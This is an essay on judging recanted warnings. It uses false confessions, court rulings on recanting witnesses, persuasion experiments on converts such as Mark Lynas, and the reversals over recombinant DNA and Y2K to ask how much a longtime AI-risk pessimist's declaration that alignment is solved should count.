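Few statements harm the speaker more than a confession to murder, yet innocent people sometimes make one. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University's law school lists 455 people in the United States whom DNA testing has cleared after conviction, and more than 100 of those cases involved false confessions. The Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States (1989 – 2020)* reports that nearly half of the false confessors in the first 375 cases were 21 or younger. In 23 cases with false confessions, the court convicted even though DNA evidence pointing to innocence was already available at trial. Sandra Hemme, whose case appears in the Innocence Project's *Annual Report 2025*, served 43 years for a murder in Missouri. The only evidence against her was confessions she made in a psychiatric hospital while heavily medicated and in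 severe pain.

These figures cover only convictions that DNA testing overturned, so they don't show what share of all confessions are false. But they do show that an outsider can misjudge whether a statement is against the speaker's interest. Police interrogators can put a suspect under intense psychological pressure, and confessing may seem the better choice to someone desperate for it to stop. A pessimist's private reasons for conceding that alignment is solved might be just as hard to see, and pressure from an employer is only one possibility.

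False confessions can also be detailed. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett found in *Substance of False Confessions* (2010) that all but two of the exonerees he studied had given rich and accurate accounts of crimes they hadn't committed. In nearly all the false-confession cases in the Duke database, prosecutors argued that only the real culprit could have known such details. Since the suspects were innocent, they must have learned the details from someone else, most likely the police.

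Something similar could happen to a pessimist who visited a developer, read its confidential test results and came away convinced. The inside details would make the announcement sound well informed, but if the developer had chosen what to show, they would mainly reflect that choice. The announcement would be stronger evidence if the pessimist had picked which records to read or had run the tests independently.

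### Why judges distrust recantations

New York judges still quote a line from the Court of Appeals' decision in *People v. Shilitano* (1916): "There is no form of proof so unreliable as recanting testimony." In May 1913 a gunman killed three men in Manhattan, two of them police officers. A jury convicted Oresto Shilitano of murdering one of the officers, largely on the testimony of five witnesses. A year later, when Shilitano was under sentence of death, all five gave sworn statements to a newspaper, the *New York World*, and four of them said they had lied at the trial.

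The judges examined why each witness had come forward. John Verno had a troubled conscience but also feared Shilitano's friends. James Morelli "felt sorry for the Kid", though he did not withdraw any of his testimony. Frank Chieffo soon withdrew his recantation and said he had made it because he feared Shilitano's brother. Nellie De Carlo, who was about 16, now said that she had slept through the shooting and that detectives had beaten her into claiming otherwise. But two days after the murders, she had told a supervisor at work that she had seen them. The trial judge found that people acting for Shilitano had offered the witnesses rewards and threatened them with violence.

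The court upheld the conviction by four votes to two. Judge Samuel Seabury argued that if a recantation guaranteed a new trial, witnesses would have the power to overturn verdicts. Judge Benjamin Cardozo added that a trial judge may order a new trial on a reasonable probability, rather than a certainty, that the new story is true. In this case the trial judge had concluded that the new stories were part of a conspiracy. Judge Hogan, dissenting, wanted a new jury to hear the witnesses. He noted that the police had kept De Carlo in custody for nine or ten months before the trial, which would have given them plenty of time to influence her original testimony.

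A century later, the New York Appellate Division had the same doubts in *People v Pringle* (2017). A shooting victim had testified that he had "no doubt" Kenneth Pringle was the gunman. More than ten years after the shooting, he swore that it had been someone else, known only as Marvin, who had reportedly died in 2008. By then the victim was an inmate in the same prison as Pringle, his memory could have faded, and Marvin, if dead, could not answer the accusation. The judges found the recantation "totally unreliable" without holding a hearing.

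### What the exoneration records show

But some recantations are true. In 1985 Cathleen Webb said she had invented the rape for which an Illinois court had convicted Gary Dotson in 1979. The trial judge found her original testimony more credible, and an appeals court agreed, but DNA tests later cleared Dotson.

In *Witness Recantation Study*, Gross and Gross (2013) studied cases from the National Registry of Exonerations, a database of people cleared after conviction in the United States. They found that 250 of 1,068 exonerations (23%) involved someone who took back an accusation after the conviction. Of these, 139 were murder cases and 67 were child sexual abuse cases.

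In the abuse cases, courts often acted fairly quickly on the recantation alone, because the accusation had usually been the main evidence that any crime had happened. In the murder cases, the speed of release depended largely on whether other evidence of innocence had already come to light. When it had, 57% of defendants were free within two years of the recantation, compared with only 8% when it had not. Half of the defendants without such evidence spent at least eight more years in prison. The registry lists all these defendants as innocent, so the judges' caution kept innocent people in prison longer.

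The study cannot show how often recantations are true, a limit it acknowledges. It covers only cases that ended in exoneration, so it leaves out false recantations and true ones that nobody believed. Gross's *What We Think, What We Know and What We Think We Know* explains that researchers have no plausible way to identify false convictions in general. The 23% is a rough guide to how often a witness recants when the conviction is wrong, and it is probably too high, since a recantation can prompt the investigation that frees someone. Nobody knows how often witnesses recant when the conviction is right, which corresponds to the false-reversal rate. Judges' distrust of recantations is therefore based on experience rather than a measured rate.

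The accuser claimed to have made a mistake in only 25 of the 250 cases. The others said that they had lied. The pattern was similar among rape exonerations, where accusers took back 9 of 55 deliberate false accusations (16%) but only 4 of 176 mistaken identifications (2%). Unlike a liar, an honest witness who picked the wrong man may never find out. A pessimist who is wrong about alignment is presumably making an honest mistake too, which is another reason to read little into pessimists' silence. About half of the 25 mistakes were in expert testimony. Those experts are the closest match in the data to a pessimist who changes their mind, but a dozen or so cases are too few to support a conclusion.

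### Questions to ask a convert

In *Pringle*, the New York Appellate Division listed six factors for judging a recantation, and most of them also make sense for a pessimist.

| Factor in New York | Equivalent for a pessimist |
|---|---|
| Whether the new account is believable in itself | Whether other researchers who examine the claimed solution find it plausible |
| The witness's demeanour | Very little, since a confident tone proves nothing about AI |
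| Evidence that supports the original testimony | Whether the incidents and arguments behind the old warnings still stand |
| The reasons given for both accounts | Why the pessimist expected disaster, and what has changed |
| Which facts from the trial the witness still affirms | Which of the old arguments the pessimist still accepts |
| A relationship that gives the witness a motive to lie | Money, work or friendship that links the pessimist to a developer |

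Listeners should also find out who had access to the pessimist, both when the original view formed and before it changed. De Carlo had spent months in police custody before she testified against Shilitano, and she was living among his father's tenants when she withdrew her testimony. Many pessimists formed their views among colleagues who already held them. If a convert now spends time with developers, their influence may explain the change of mind, but the influence of those earlier colleagues may explain the original view equally well.

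De Carlo's remark to her supervisor was persuasive because she made it before either side had much chance to influence her. If one side suggests that a witness is speaking under a recent improper influence, the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* let the other side answer with an earlier remark of this kind that matches the testimony. Pessimists could create similar evidence by publishing, before any job offer arrives, a list of the results that would change their minds.

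### Events and judgements

The comparison with witnesses is limited because a witness reports an event, while a researcher reports a judgement. De Carlo knew whether she had seen the shooting or slept through it, so if the judges had been sure she was sincere, they would have had most of their answer. The exception for statements against interest also tests sincerity, since a person's willingness to say something that harms their own interests suggests only that they believe it. Nobody has yet seen how a superintelligence behaves, so a pessimist could sincerely declare alignment solved and still be wrong.

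Courts judge expert opinions under a separate rule, Rule 702, which requires the side calling the expert to show that the opinion probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The expert's earlier opinions are not part of this test. A declaration that alignment is solved would have trouble passing it, whoever made the declaration, if the supporting facts came from weaker systems and researchers disagreed about whether those facts applied to stronger ones.

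A change of mind is also less suspicious in a researcher than in an eyewitness, because a researcher keeps getting new evidence and ought to use it. Someone who saw a shooting learns little more about it over the next ten years, so a changed story needs explaining.

The old account is still worth considering in either case. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* set December 1, 2026 as the date for a change to Rule 801 on witnesses who contradict themselves. According to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note*, the change lets lawyers use all of a testifying witness's earlier contradictory statements as evidence of the facts, not just to attack the witness's credibility. A pessimist's published arguments deserve similar treatment, because they may be sound even if the pessimist no longer believes them.

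Hogan thought that when a court cannot tell which of two accounts is true, it should avoid the greater evil. Shilitano faced execution, so Hogan gave the recantations the benefit of the doubt. When a pessimist declares alignment solved, the same principle favours the original warning. If listeners cannot tell whether the pessimist was right before or after changing sides, the greater evil would be to trust the reversal wrongly and build a superintelligence, because nobody could undo that mistake.

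## Experiments on whether audiences trust people who changed sides

Most people would hear about a pessimist's change of mind from a headline or a video clip and judge it within minutes, without being able to question the pessimist. Psychologists have studied how audiences respond to converts since at least the 1970s. The experiments below dealt with subjects such as alcohol, vaccines and crops rather than AI, but they give some idea of how audiences might respond to a converted pessimist.

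### Mark Lynas's change of mind

In 2001 the British environmentalist Mark Lynas threw a cream pie in the face of Bjorn Lomborg, a critic of environmental alarm, at a book signing in Oxford. In 2013 Lynas told a farming conference in Oxford that he had been wrong to oppose genetically modified crops. Discover's *The Knotty Biotech Issue* describes the mixed reception. The paleoanthropologist John Hawks thought the new position looked "transparently opportunistic", since Lynas now made more from books than he had from activism. The article's writer called this unfair, because Lynas had published two books before he changed his mind.

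Some campaigners against GM crops later disputed that Lynas had ever been one of their leaders. He went on to work with the Cornell Alliance for Science, which promotes agricultural biotechnology and started with money from the Gates Foundation. These details affect how much his conversion should count, though they don't bear on whether GM crops are safe. A minor figure would have had less to lose by leaving the movement than a leader, and a speaker who hopes for a new career has something to gain. An audience that sees only the speech can't judge whether either was true of him.

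### The Lynas experiment

In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues used clips from the speech to test whether a convert persuades people better than an ordinary advocate, and why. In spring 2017 they showed each of 727 American adults one of three videos.

In the advocacy video, Lynas simply argued that GM crops need less insecticide, that they bring billions of dollars to farmers in developing countries, that farmers want them enough to pirate them, and that they are safer and more precise than conventional methods. In the short conversion video, he made the same points, but first described the opposite beliefs he used to hold and called them myths. In the long conversion video, he also explained how he had changed his mind. He relied on science in his climate change campaigning, but realised that the anti-GM movement he helped to lead was rejecting it,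 so he read the research.

Afterwards the viewers answered five questions about GM crops, such as whether they would be comfortable eating them and whether they would support a ban. The researchers combined the answers into one attitude score. Viewers then used seven-point scales to rate Lynas's credibility, including his honesty and expertise, and the strength of his four arguments.

| Video | Length | Viewers who thought he had changed his mind | Argument strength, compared with advocacy | Credibility, compared with advocacy |
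|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | 1 min 30 s | 54% | – | – |
| Short conversion | 1 min 23 s | 92% | +0.28 | +0.02 |
| Long conversion | 3 min 15 s | 91% | +0.28 | +0.13 |

Both conversion videos made the arguments seem stronger, while the differences in credibility were small enough to be due to chance. Viewers who rated the arguments one point higher tended to score 0.53 higher on attitude. Multiplying that by the 0.28-point rise in perceived argument strength gives a gain in attitude of about 0.15 through stronger-seeming arguments (95% confidence interval about 0.04 to 0.26), or a fifth of a standard deviation. Viewers' guesses about why Lynas had switched, such as whether he had gathered new information or been manipulated by others, did not account for any gain. The longer explanation did not appear to add anything either. The researchers summarized their conclusion in the article's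 subtitle, "Strong Arguments, Not Costly Signals".

I think the subtitle is too confident. More than half of the people who saw the advocacy video also believed that Lynas had changed his mind, perhaps because the title card introduced him as the author of two books on the climate. If much of the comparison group already thought he was a convert, the experiment would have had trouble detecting any extra credit that converts receive. The text reports no effect on credibility in the long conversion video, but the printed confidence interval, 0.002 to 0.023, narrowly excludes zero. If that interval is right, credibility played a tiny part.

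The viewers also gave their opinions of GM crops before they rated the arguments. Someone who had warmed to GM crops for some other reason might then have rated the arguments generously. Some rating questions, such as whether an argument "helped me feel confident about GM crops", come close to asking about the attitude itself. Lyons and colleagues could randomize only which video each viewer saw, so they can't be sure that stronger-seeming arguments caused the change in attitude.

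The converts may not even have done better overall. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, a press release about the experiment, Lyons says that people who saw a conversion message had a more favourable attitude to GM foods, but the article gives no separate test of that overall difference. Its figures add up to an advantage of 0.08 for the short conversion video and 0.13 for the long one. With around 200 people in each group, the margin of error would be roughly 0.15 either way, so the true effect could be zero.

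Only 8% of the viewers said they knew a lot about GM crops, and 19% considered the issue very or extremely important. The researchers suggest repeating the test with people who have strong opinions, and with a convert who moves in the opposite direction. A typical member of the public may be about as undecided on AI risk as these viewers were on GM crops, but the people who fund, regulate or build advanced AI are probably much harder to persuade.

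### Reformed drinkers and vaccine sceptics

In older experiments, the speaker's credibility explained more of the persuasion. Lyons and colleagues describe one from 1973 by the psychologist Donald Dutton, who found that audiences trusted "maverick" speakers more than speakers who kept to their organisation's line, and changed their opinions more after hearing them. Dutton's mavericks had abandoned a career, a much larger and more visible sacrifice than giving a speech, which may be why credibility mattered more in his experiment than in the one with Lynas.

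*The convert as a credible communicator* (Levine and Valle, 1975) compared a former alcoholic with a lifelong teetotaller. When both delivered the same impersonal message against drinking, participants rated the former alcoholic and his message more favourably. They liked him even more when he spoke in the first person, and when he had once drunk far more than they did rather than about the same amount.

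Since the wording was identical, the speaker's past must explain why participants responded differently to the former alcoholic and the teetotaller. But only the former alcoholic had lived with the effects of drink, so participants may have been crediting his experience rather than his change of mind. A pessimist who declares alignment solved has no such advantage over an optimist, because neither has experience with a superintelligence.

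Newer experiments on COVID-19 vaccines suggest that a convert is most persuasive to people who share the convert's old doubts. Medical Xpress (2022) describes one in which participants read about Jamie, who hesitated over the vaccine until reassured by a brother-in-law who was a doctor. The researchers concluded that the convert's initial state of mind needs to match the audience's. University of Kansas' *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations* reports a later experiment on adults who had never had a COVID-19 vaccine. Conversion stories improved their attitudes, but the effect varied with how hesitant they had been about vaccines in general.

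This is hard to reconcile with the drinking experiment, in which the convert with the more extreme past did better. Yudkowsky once put the chance of death by AI at 99.5%. It is therefore unclear whether that past would make him a more impressive convert, or whether most listeners would learn little from his change of mind because they never shared his old view.

### How listeners explain the switch

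According to Lyons and colleagues, the psychologists Taly Reich and Zakary Tormala argued in 2013 that when speakers unexpectedly contradict their earlier position, listeners ask why. If listeners decide that the speaker has learned something or thought harder, they find the message more persuasive. In Reich and Tormala's experiments, this depended on the speaker giving strong arguments. When the arguments were weak, listeners came up with less flattering explanations, and the contradiction could backfire. Listeners also had to trust the speaker already, according to Scientific American's *The Upside of Uncertainty*, which says a contradiction can then lead them to consider the message more carefully.

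Listeners can think a speaker is biased and still trust them. *Consuming Information from Sources Perceived as Biased versus Untrustworthy* (Wallace, Wegener and Petty, 2020) treats bias and untrustworthiness as separate faults. Listeners expect a sincere but biased speaker to keep taking the same side, so a switch surprises them. A dishonest speaker might say anything, so a switch is less surprising and less informative. Consistent with this account, Mimikama's *Almost as unbelievable as fake news* mentions a finding that changing position made a biased source more credible but did not help a dishonest one. Critics who consider Yudkowsky sincere but one-sided would therefore have reason to take notice if he reversed, while critics who think he exaggerates for attention could dismiss the reversal as another attempt to get it.

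Listeners also seem to care whom the switch hurts. In *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) gave 66 students the opening of an essay about who should receive a university scholarship. In one version the writer argued that he should get it himself, and in the other he recommended a rival. On a scale from −3 to +3, readers rated his trustworthiness at 0.83 when he argued for himself and 1.86 when he recommended the rival.

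In other versions, the scholarship would go to a whole group. Johnston was Black and his parents had not attended the university, so readers expected him to favour minority students over the children of alumni. When he favoured the children of alumni, readers were surprised but did not trust him more. They rated his trustworthiness at 0.87, compared with 1.36 when he backed minority students, a difference that could have been due to chance. A follow-up with 48 students added a white writer whose parents were alumni and again found no gain in trust. Petty and colleagues suggest that people who go against their own group can look both principled and disloyal.

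A pessimist such as Yudkowsky who declared alignment solved would lose personally, but he would also be abandoning colleagues, donors and readers who had organised their lives around his warnings. The scholarship experiment suggests that he would gain trust from people who noticed his own loss, and perhaps none from people who saw him as deserting his friends.

The kind of sacrifice may also affect how carefully people check the arguments. In a second experiment, Petty and colleagues gave 288 students a full article that proposed waiving tuition for certain students in return for service to the university. In one version the writer argued that the savings could pay for outstanding professors, and in another that they could pay for shrubbery and paint. Readers distinguished more sharply between the strong and weak arguments when the writer had gone against his own group. This could help explain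 the Lynas result, since he too had broken with his group, and closer attention would make good arguments seem stronger.

Petty and colleagues cite earlier work that found the opposite effect when a writer sacrificed his own interest. Readers trusted him more and examined his arguments less, especially if they did not much enjoy thinking. Justice O'Connor had a similar worry in *Williamson*, where Harris's damaging admission made his claims about someone else more credible. If a pessimist visibly gave up a great deal to declare alignment solved, some listeners might accept the claim without checking it.

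### Claims that go against a known leaning

The theory behind Nixon's trip to China implies that people should give extra weight to a claim that goes against the speaker's leaning. Young and de-Wit (2025), in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, tested whether they do, and by how much. They asked 145 people in Britain to read conversations in which James tells Anne what a source said about a new government policy. The source was either the head of a policy research institute or a construction worker, and supported the government, supported the opposition or was neutral. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how confident Anne should be that the policy was beneficial.

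Participants gave more weight to biased sources who spoke against their own side than to those who spoke for it. Young and de-Wit also used Bayes' rule to calculate what each participant should have answered, given that person's own estimates of the sources' bias and expertise. These predictions explained 95% of the variation in average answers across conditions. The effect of speaking against one's own side was slightly larger than predicted, by about 3.5 points. In one case, a pro-government construction worker who called a policy harmful moved participants about nine points further than a neutral construction worker did, although the model predicted that the two would be almost equally persuasive. Young and de-Wit suspect this reflects noise in the predictions, since nothing similar happened with the research institute heads.

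These sources had a known leaning and made one claim that did not fit it, but none had changed their mind, so the experiment supports only part of the case for believing converts. It shows that people can sensibly take a speaker's bias into account when someone tells them what it is, but with a real pessimist they would have to work out the bias themselves.

The political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the Nixon case more directly in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). In survey experiments, they found that hawkish leaders were better able than dovish ones to win public support for conciliation with a foreign rival, partly because people had more confidence in the policy when a hawk proposed it. The hawk's advantage persisted whether or not the attempt at peace succeeded.

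### The difference between persuading people and being evidence

A message can change what people believe without being good evidence. Good evidence for a claim has a high likelihood ratio, meaning it is much more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. An experiment can measure persuasion without providing any information about that ratio. GM crops were equally safe whether people saw Lynas's advocacy video or his conversion, so the difference between the two groups' attitudes doesn't indicate how safe the crops are.

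Lyons and colleagues cite a US National Academies review that concluded that GM crops are as safe as conventional ones, so any viewers the conversion videos persuaded moved towards the scientific consensus. The researchers warn that the same technique could move an audience away from it. Their references include an essay titled "How I Saw the Light About Race", from the white-nationalist magazine *American Renaissance*.

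To learn whether converts tend to be right, researchers would need a different kind of study. They would have to collect reversals on questions that have since been settled, including reversals that persuaded nobody, and count how many were correct. They would also need to know how often people who started on the same side kept their view, and whether they were right to do so. Random assignment doesn't help, because researchers can't assign someone a genuine change of mind.

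For the same reason, an unimpressed audience does not prove that converts deserve no extra trust. If a pessimist had only a 2% chance of wrongly declaring alignment solved, the declaration would be strong evidence even if every listener ignored it. The people who watched Lynas seem to have given little thought to his reliability, and perhaps they should have given it more.

### A declaration without reasons that others can check

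A longtime pessimist might announce that alignment is solved but give no reasons that others can examine, perhaps because the reasons are confidential test results or an impression formed over months of working with the models. The Lynas experiment suggests that such an announcement would not move the public much. If Lynas's conversion persuaded people, it did so mainly by making his arguments seem stronger, and this announcement would contain no arguments.

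The success of the short conversion video is not a counterexample, because although the video left out how Lynas had changed his mind, it kept his reasons for supporting GM crops and his replies to his old objections. Nobody in the experiment saw him announce that he had changed sides without giving his reasons, so the results cannot settle how people would react to a pessimist who did that.

The students who read about the scholarship saw essay openings that stated a position without supporting arguments, which is close to a bare announcement. They still trusted Johnston more when he gave up the money. So a pessimist who gave something up by declaring alignment solved might gain some trust even without offering arguments. But the students rated whether Johnston was trustworthy, sincere and honest, and a sincere pessimist can still be wrong about alignment.

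When a pessimist announces a reversal without giving reasons, careful listeners also have less evidence to judge it by, because the remaining pessimists can't check the reasons for flaws. Listeners then have to rely on how often pessimists in general reverse wrongly, which no one has measured. The announcement is still evidence, and probably stronger evidence than an optimist's, but they can't tell how much stronger.

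It also isn't enough for the reasons to sound good. Lyons and colleagues measured how strong the arguments seemed to people who mostly knew little about the subject, and arguments about alignment are at least as hard for outsiders to judge. An eloquent convert might well persuade more of the public with a bad argument than an awkward speaker would with a good one. The reaction of specialists who have read the argument and want to refute it is a better test than how many people it convinces.

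## Three withdrawn warnings whose outcomes are known

Experiments can show whether a convert persuades people, but only later events can show whether the convert was right. In each of the three cases below, experts raised an alarm and then withdrew it, and the outcome is known. The biologists who stopped worrying about spliced DNA were right, as was the computer consultant who announced that the world had avoided disaster at the turn of the millennium. The rocket manufacturer that approved a launch it had opposed earlier the same evening was wrong, and seven astronauts died.

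### The recombinant DNA warning of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object. Laboratories used *E. coli* for such work, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, so an escaped hybrid might carry tumour genes into people. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

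By 1973 a new enzyme had made it easy to splice almost any DNA, and biologists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues in April 1974 to draft a public letter. Four more scientists added their names, and *Science* published the letter that July. The signatories included Daniel Nathans, Norton Zinder and James Watson, as well as Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had recently used the technique to put new genes into bacteria.

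They asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could carry it into new hosts. The pause was to last until researchers had better assessed the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

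Unlike Yudkowsky, the signatories had therefore said in advance what would let them withdraw their warning. They also had not predicted a disaster. Berg wrote in 1979 that they had signed because they wanted the question examined before the research went ahead at full speed, not because they were convinced of imminent danger. He was never a pessimist of Yudkowsky's kind, so he had much less to retract than Yudkowsky would.

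Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines the following year. For the most dangerous experiments, researchers had to work behind airlocks and shower on the way out. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

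### What Berg and Nathans took back

In a letter dated October 17, 1977, the writer, apparently Berg, said that three years of experience and closer analysis had changed his assessment of the risks. He had feared that the research might spread new organisms and endanger people, but he now thought that the available evidence did not support this. He also opposed a House bill to regulate the research. The writer seems to be Berg because he mentions the concern that he and others had expressed three years earlier, and his closing sentence is almost identical to one that Berg had drafted in September.

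Berg had written that sentence for a joint statement. On September 13, Berg (1977) sent Nathans four versions to choose from. He had used ideas from Cohen and David Hogness, another of the eleven, and hoped the result was closer to something they could all accept. Zinder wanted to wait until the situation was clearer. Berg disagreed, but not firmly. He had heard that Senator Edward Kennedy was withdrawing a similar bill, and he thought the statement would be unnecessary if the House bill failed as well.

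This suggests that the signatories did not mainly want to set the record straight. Scientists who had alarmed the public over very little might feel they owed it a correction whatever Congress did, but Berg was thinking of a correction that would help defeat a bill. He may have been sincere about the risks, but politics influenced whether and when the public would hear from the group.

The wording also hardened over the winter. *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)* (Berg, 1977), which its catalogue entry dates to September, called the original concern "premature, and probably, unwarranted" and included an admission that more experiments were needed on how well modified organisms survive. Berg's later draft called the fears "exaggerated and unwarranted" and dropped the admission. It also dropped a proposal, found in one of the September versions, for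 a panel of laymen, scientists and officials to review the evidence independently.

The later draft probably dates from early 1978, because it contains the passages that Nathans (1978) questioned in a letter of February 14. Nathans agreed with the proposed statement and thought it timely. He asked whether anyone had really isolated the gene for somatostatin, a hormone that Berg had listed among the technique's successes, and he preferred to leave out a mention of public anxiety. He did not object to what the draft said about risk.

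Berg and Nathans were evidently willing to sign, but it is unclear who else was, or whether the joint statement ever appeared in print, so it would be wrong to say that the eleven scientists withdrew their warning together. In June 1977, however, most of the molecular biologists at another conference stated publicly that they and others had exaggerated the hazards, according to Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*.

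### How good the evidence was

The later draft gave several reasons for the change of mind. Experts in infectious disease agreed almost unanimously that K-12, the feeble strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, could not settle in a healthy gut and would not become dangerous if it acquired a little foreign DNA. In tests, modified bacteria lost out to their unmodified relatives unless conditions favoured the modified ones. There were also growing signs that similar combinations of genes arise in nature, and scientists had carried out more than 250 investigations without any indication of harm.

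The judgement about K-12 was the strongest of these reasons. It answered Pollack's original objection and came from specialists in infection, a subject in which Fredrickson points out that many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training. The 250 harmless investigations were much weaker evidence. Even if each was an independent trial, seeing no accidents in 250 is compatible with an accident rate above 1% per investigation. The researchers had also worked under precautions for part of that time, and a cancer might take decades to appear.

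Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, made a narrower reversal. He had agreed to the moratorium in 1974 and later served on the NIH committee that assessed the risks. He came to regard experiments with the E. coli strain K-12 as harmless and called for looser rules on them. Curtiss (1977) also criticized how bills in Congress defined recombinant DNA. Other scientists could examine his safety claim without waiting for a disaster, because it concerned a single organism that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. A pessimist's claim that one particular AI model was safe would be roughly similar, but no one can yet examine a superintelligence in the same way.

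### What the scientists stood to gain

Berg gave up an experiment when he became worried, and in the 1974 letter he asked his whole field to make similar sacrifices. So the warning went against his own interests, while withdrawing it was likely to free him and his colleagues from rules, inspections and paperwork. An observer should therefore have given the warning more weight than the withdrawal.

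He also disliked regulation before he announced that he had changed his mind about the risks. In February 1977 he told Fredrickson, then the director of the NIH, that three of the proposed laws might do more damage to the nation's health than the experiments. He thought it was futile to argue further about the science without new data. By October he was citing the evidence as a reason to reject legislation. Because new evidence had arrived by then, this doesn't prove bias, but he would have wanted to find the evidence reassuring.

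In the same February letter, Berg wrote that there was "unquestionably" a need to make every laboratory, including those of private companies, follow the NIH guidelines, and he suggested a mild law or an executive order. A year later, Congress was considering something similar. Zimmerman's summary, *The Recombinant DNA Act*, which Nathans enclosed with his letter, describes a two-year measure that would extend the guidelines' safety requirements to all public and private research. The joint draft nevertheless rejected any special legislation, on the grounds that existing health law gave the government enough power. Berg may have decided that smaller risks no longer justified a new law. He had also been through a year of bitter politics, and by January 1979 he was telling a senator that society had more to fear from government intrusion into science than from recombinant DNA.

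Some of Berg's colleagues also had money at stake. Stanford sought a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method during the moratorium, although some of its biochemists had reservations. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Berg co-founded a biotechnology company, DNAX, only in 1980, so in 1977 his strongest interest was probably the freedom to do research.

Critics emphasised such interests at the time. Park and Thacher, who belonged to Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists, argued that researchers whose careers depended on exploiting a discovery quickly would weigh its risks differently from the people living near the laboratory. They also complained that most members of the panel that wrote the NIH guidelines were scientists who used the technique or planned to, and that some of the panel's advisers had commercial interests in it. The group's suspicion predated the reversals,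 since *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, by Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues, had raised the hazards before the guidelines existed.

Local critics brought the question into public debate. Susan Wright, a faculty member at the University of Michigan, objected to the university's plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory, and in 1976 the university held a two-day forum that drew more than 600 people. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council had the city manager choose a board of residents to examine the hazards of research that Harvard was planning. The board included a nurse, a social worker and an engineer, and heard 75 hours of testimony. Sheldon Krimsky, one of its members, wrote that many assurances of safety did not rest on hard data. Scientists had argued by analogy and extrapolated much too far from a few results, and some members doubted that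 results obtained under ideal conditions would hold in ordinary laboratories. The board let the research go ahead under stricter rules than the NIH required, and it wanted a national register of laboratory workers so that doctors could detect slow-acting harm.

Krimsky's complaint about the evidence and the complaint about interests were both fair, but neither showed that the research was dangerous. Park and Thacher acknowledged that experts with the right politics would not necessarily be more reliable on technical matters. They also reported that staff in one typical laboratory often ignored the guidelines. If this was common, the lack of accidents was slightly better evidence of safety than it seemed, because the bacteria had had more chances to escape.

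### How the judgement has held up

Within a few years, experience with modified organisms showed that the dangers were minimal, according to the National Library of Medicine. None of the bills of the 1970s became law, and the NIH amended its guidelines as researchers learned more. Half a century of work with K-12 has given no reason to revive the original fear. This does not apply to everything biologists can now do, and they still argue about whether anyone should make dangerous viruses more transmissible.

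Berg was therefore right about K-12, even though he had an interest in the answer and chose when to speak for political reasons. An audience that ignored him on those grounds would have missed good evidence from the infection specialists, but it could have learned the same thing from the specialists directly, with less cause for suspicion.

He said in a March 1977 television interview, recounted in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*, that giving the original warning had been the right thing to do "in that time and place". Someone who asks for a pause while others investigate was not wrong to ask just because the investigation turns out well. A pessimist who has predicted extinction would find this defence harder to use.

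### The Year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer, noticed this in 1978 and told his boss, who replied that somebody would fix it in the next 22 years. In September 1993 the magazine *Computerworld* published de Jager's article "Doomsday 2000". He told Columbia Engineering that he worked on nothing else from then until 2000. Much later he told IT World Canada that the article was "rather boring" and that the headline was not his. But he had written in it that his profession had promised to make life easier and had delivered a catastrophe.

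In March 1999, nine months before the date change, de Jager published a sequel called "Doomsday Avoided". The Los Angeles Times' *Awareness Is Helping Cool the Y2K Fever* quotes his view that the industry had "finally broken the back" of the problem. He reasoned that most companies, if not all, had repaired their systems or were repairing them. He thought the real difficulty had always been managers' refusal to believe that anything was wrong, since programmers knew how to correct the code.

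So de Jager was announcing that people were at last doing the work, not that they had finished it, though the headline sounded more final. A pessimist who became confident because every AI developer had started to take alignment seriously would be making a similar claim. The large difference is that programmers in 1999 already knew what a correct repair looked like.

The journalist Rachel Chalmers reported de Jager's reasons in more detail. He had worried most about finance, telecommunications and electricity, because society would quickly break down without them. He now expected the banks to have problems but not a catastrophe, and he was keeping his own money in one. He thought telephones would work even if the bills came late. He was less sure about the power companies, whose public statements were evasive. Private conversations had persuaded him that their systems were ready and that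 only their lawyers were being cautious, but nobody outside those conversations could check this.

Independent tests supported the general picture. A forum of eight large American telephone companies had run nearly 2,000 tests without finding a serious problem. The research firm Giga had warned about the small processors inside power plants and hospital equipment, but withdrew its warning in January 1999 after finding that only about 3% had even minor faults. However, California's technology department reported that it had cleared 75% of the state's critical systems, and three days later the auditor general's office reported that two-thirds were not ready. Several experts suspected that companies and agencies were presenting their progress too favourably.

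Other prominent pessimists read this evidence differently. Edward Yardeni, the chief economist at Deutsche Bank Securities, lowered his probability of a long global recession from 70% to 45%, and said he would be happy to drop the warning entirely. Edward Yourdon, who had written 25 books on software, became more pessimistic. He pointed out that about 15% of large programming projects finish late, and that programmers usually introduce one new error for every thousand lines they write. These figures were sound for ordinary projects, and de Jager did not address them in his announcement.

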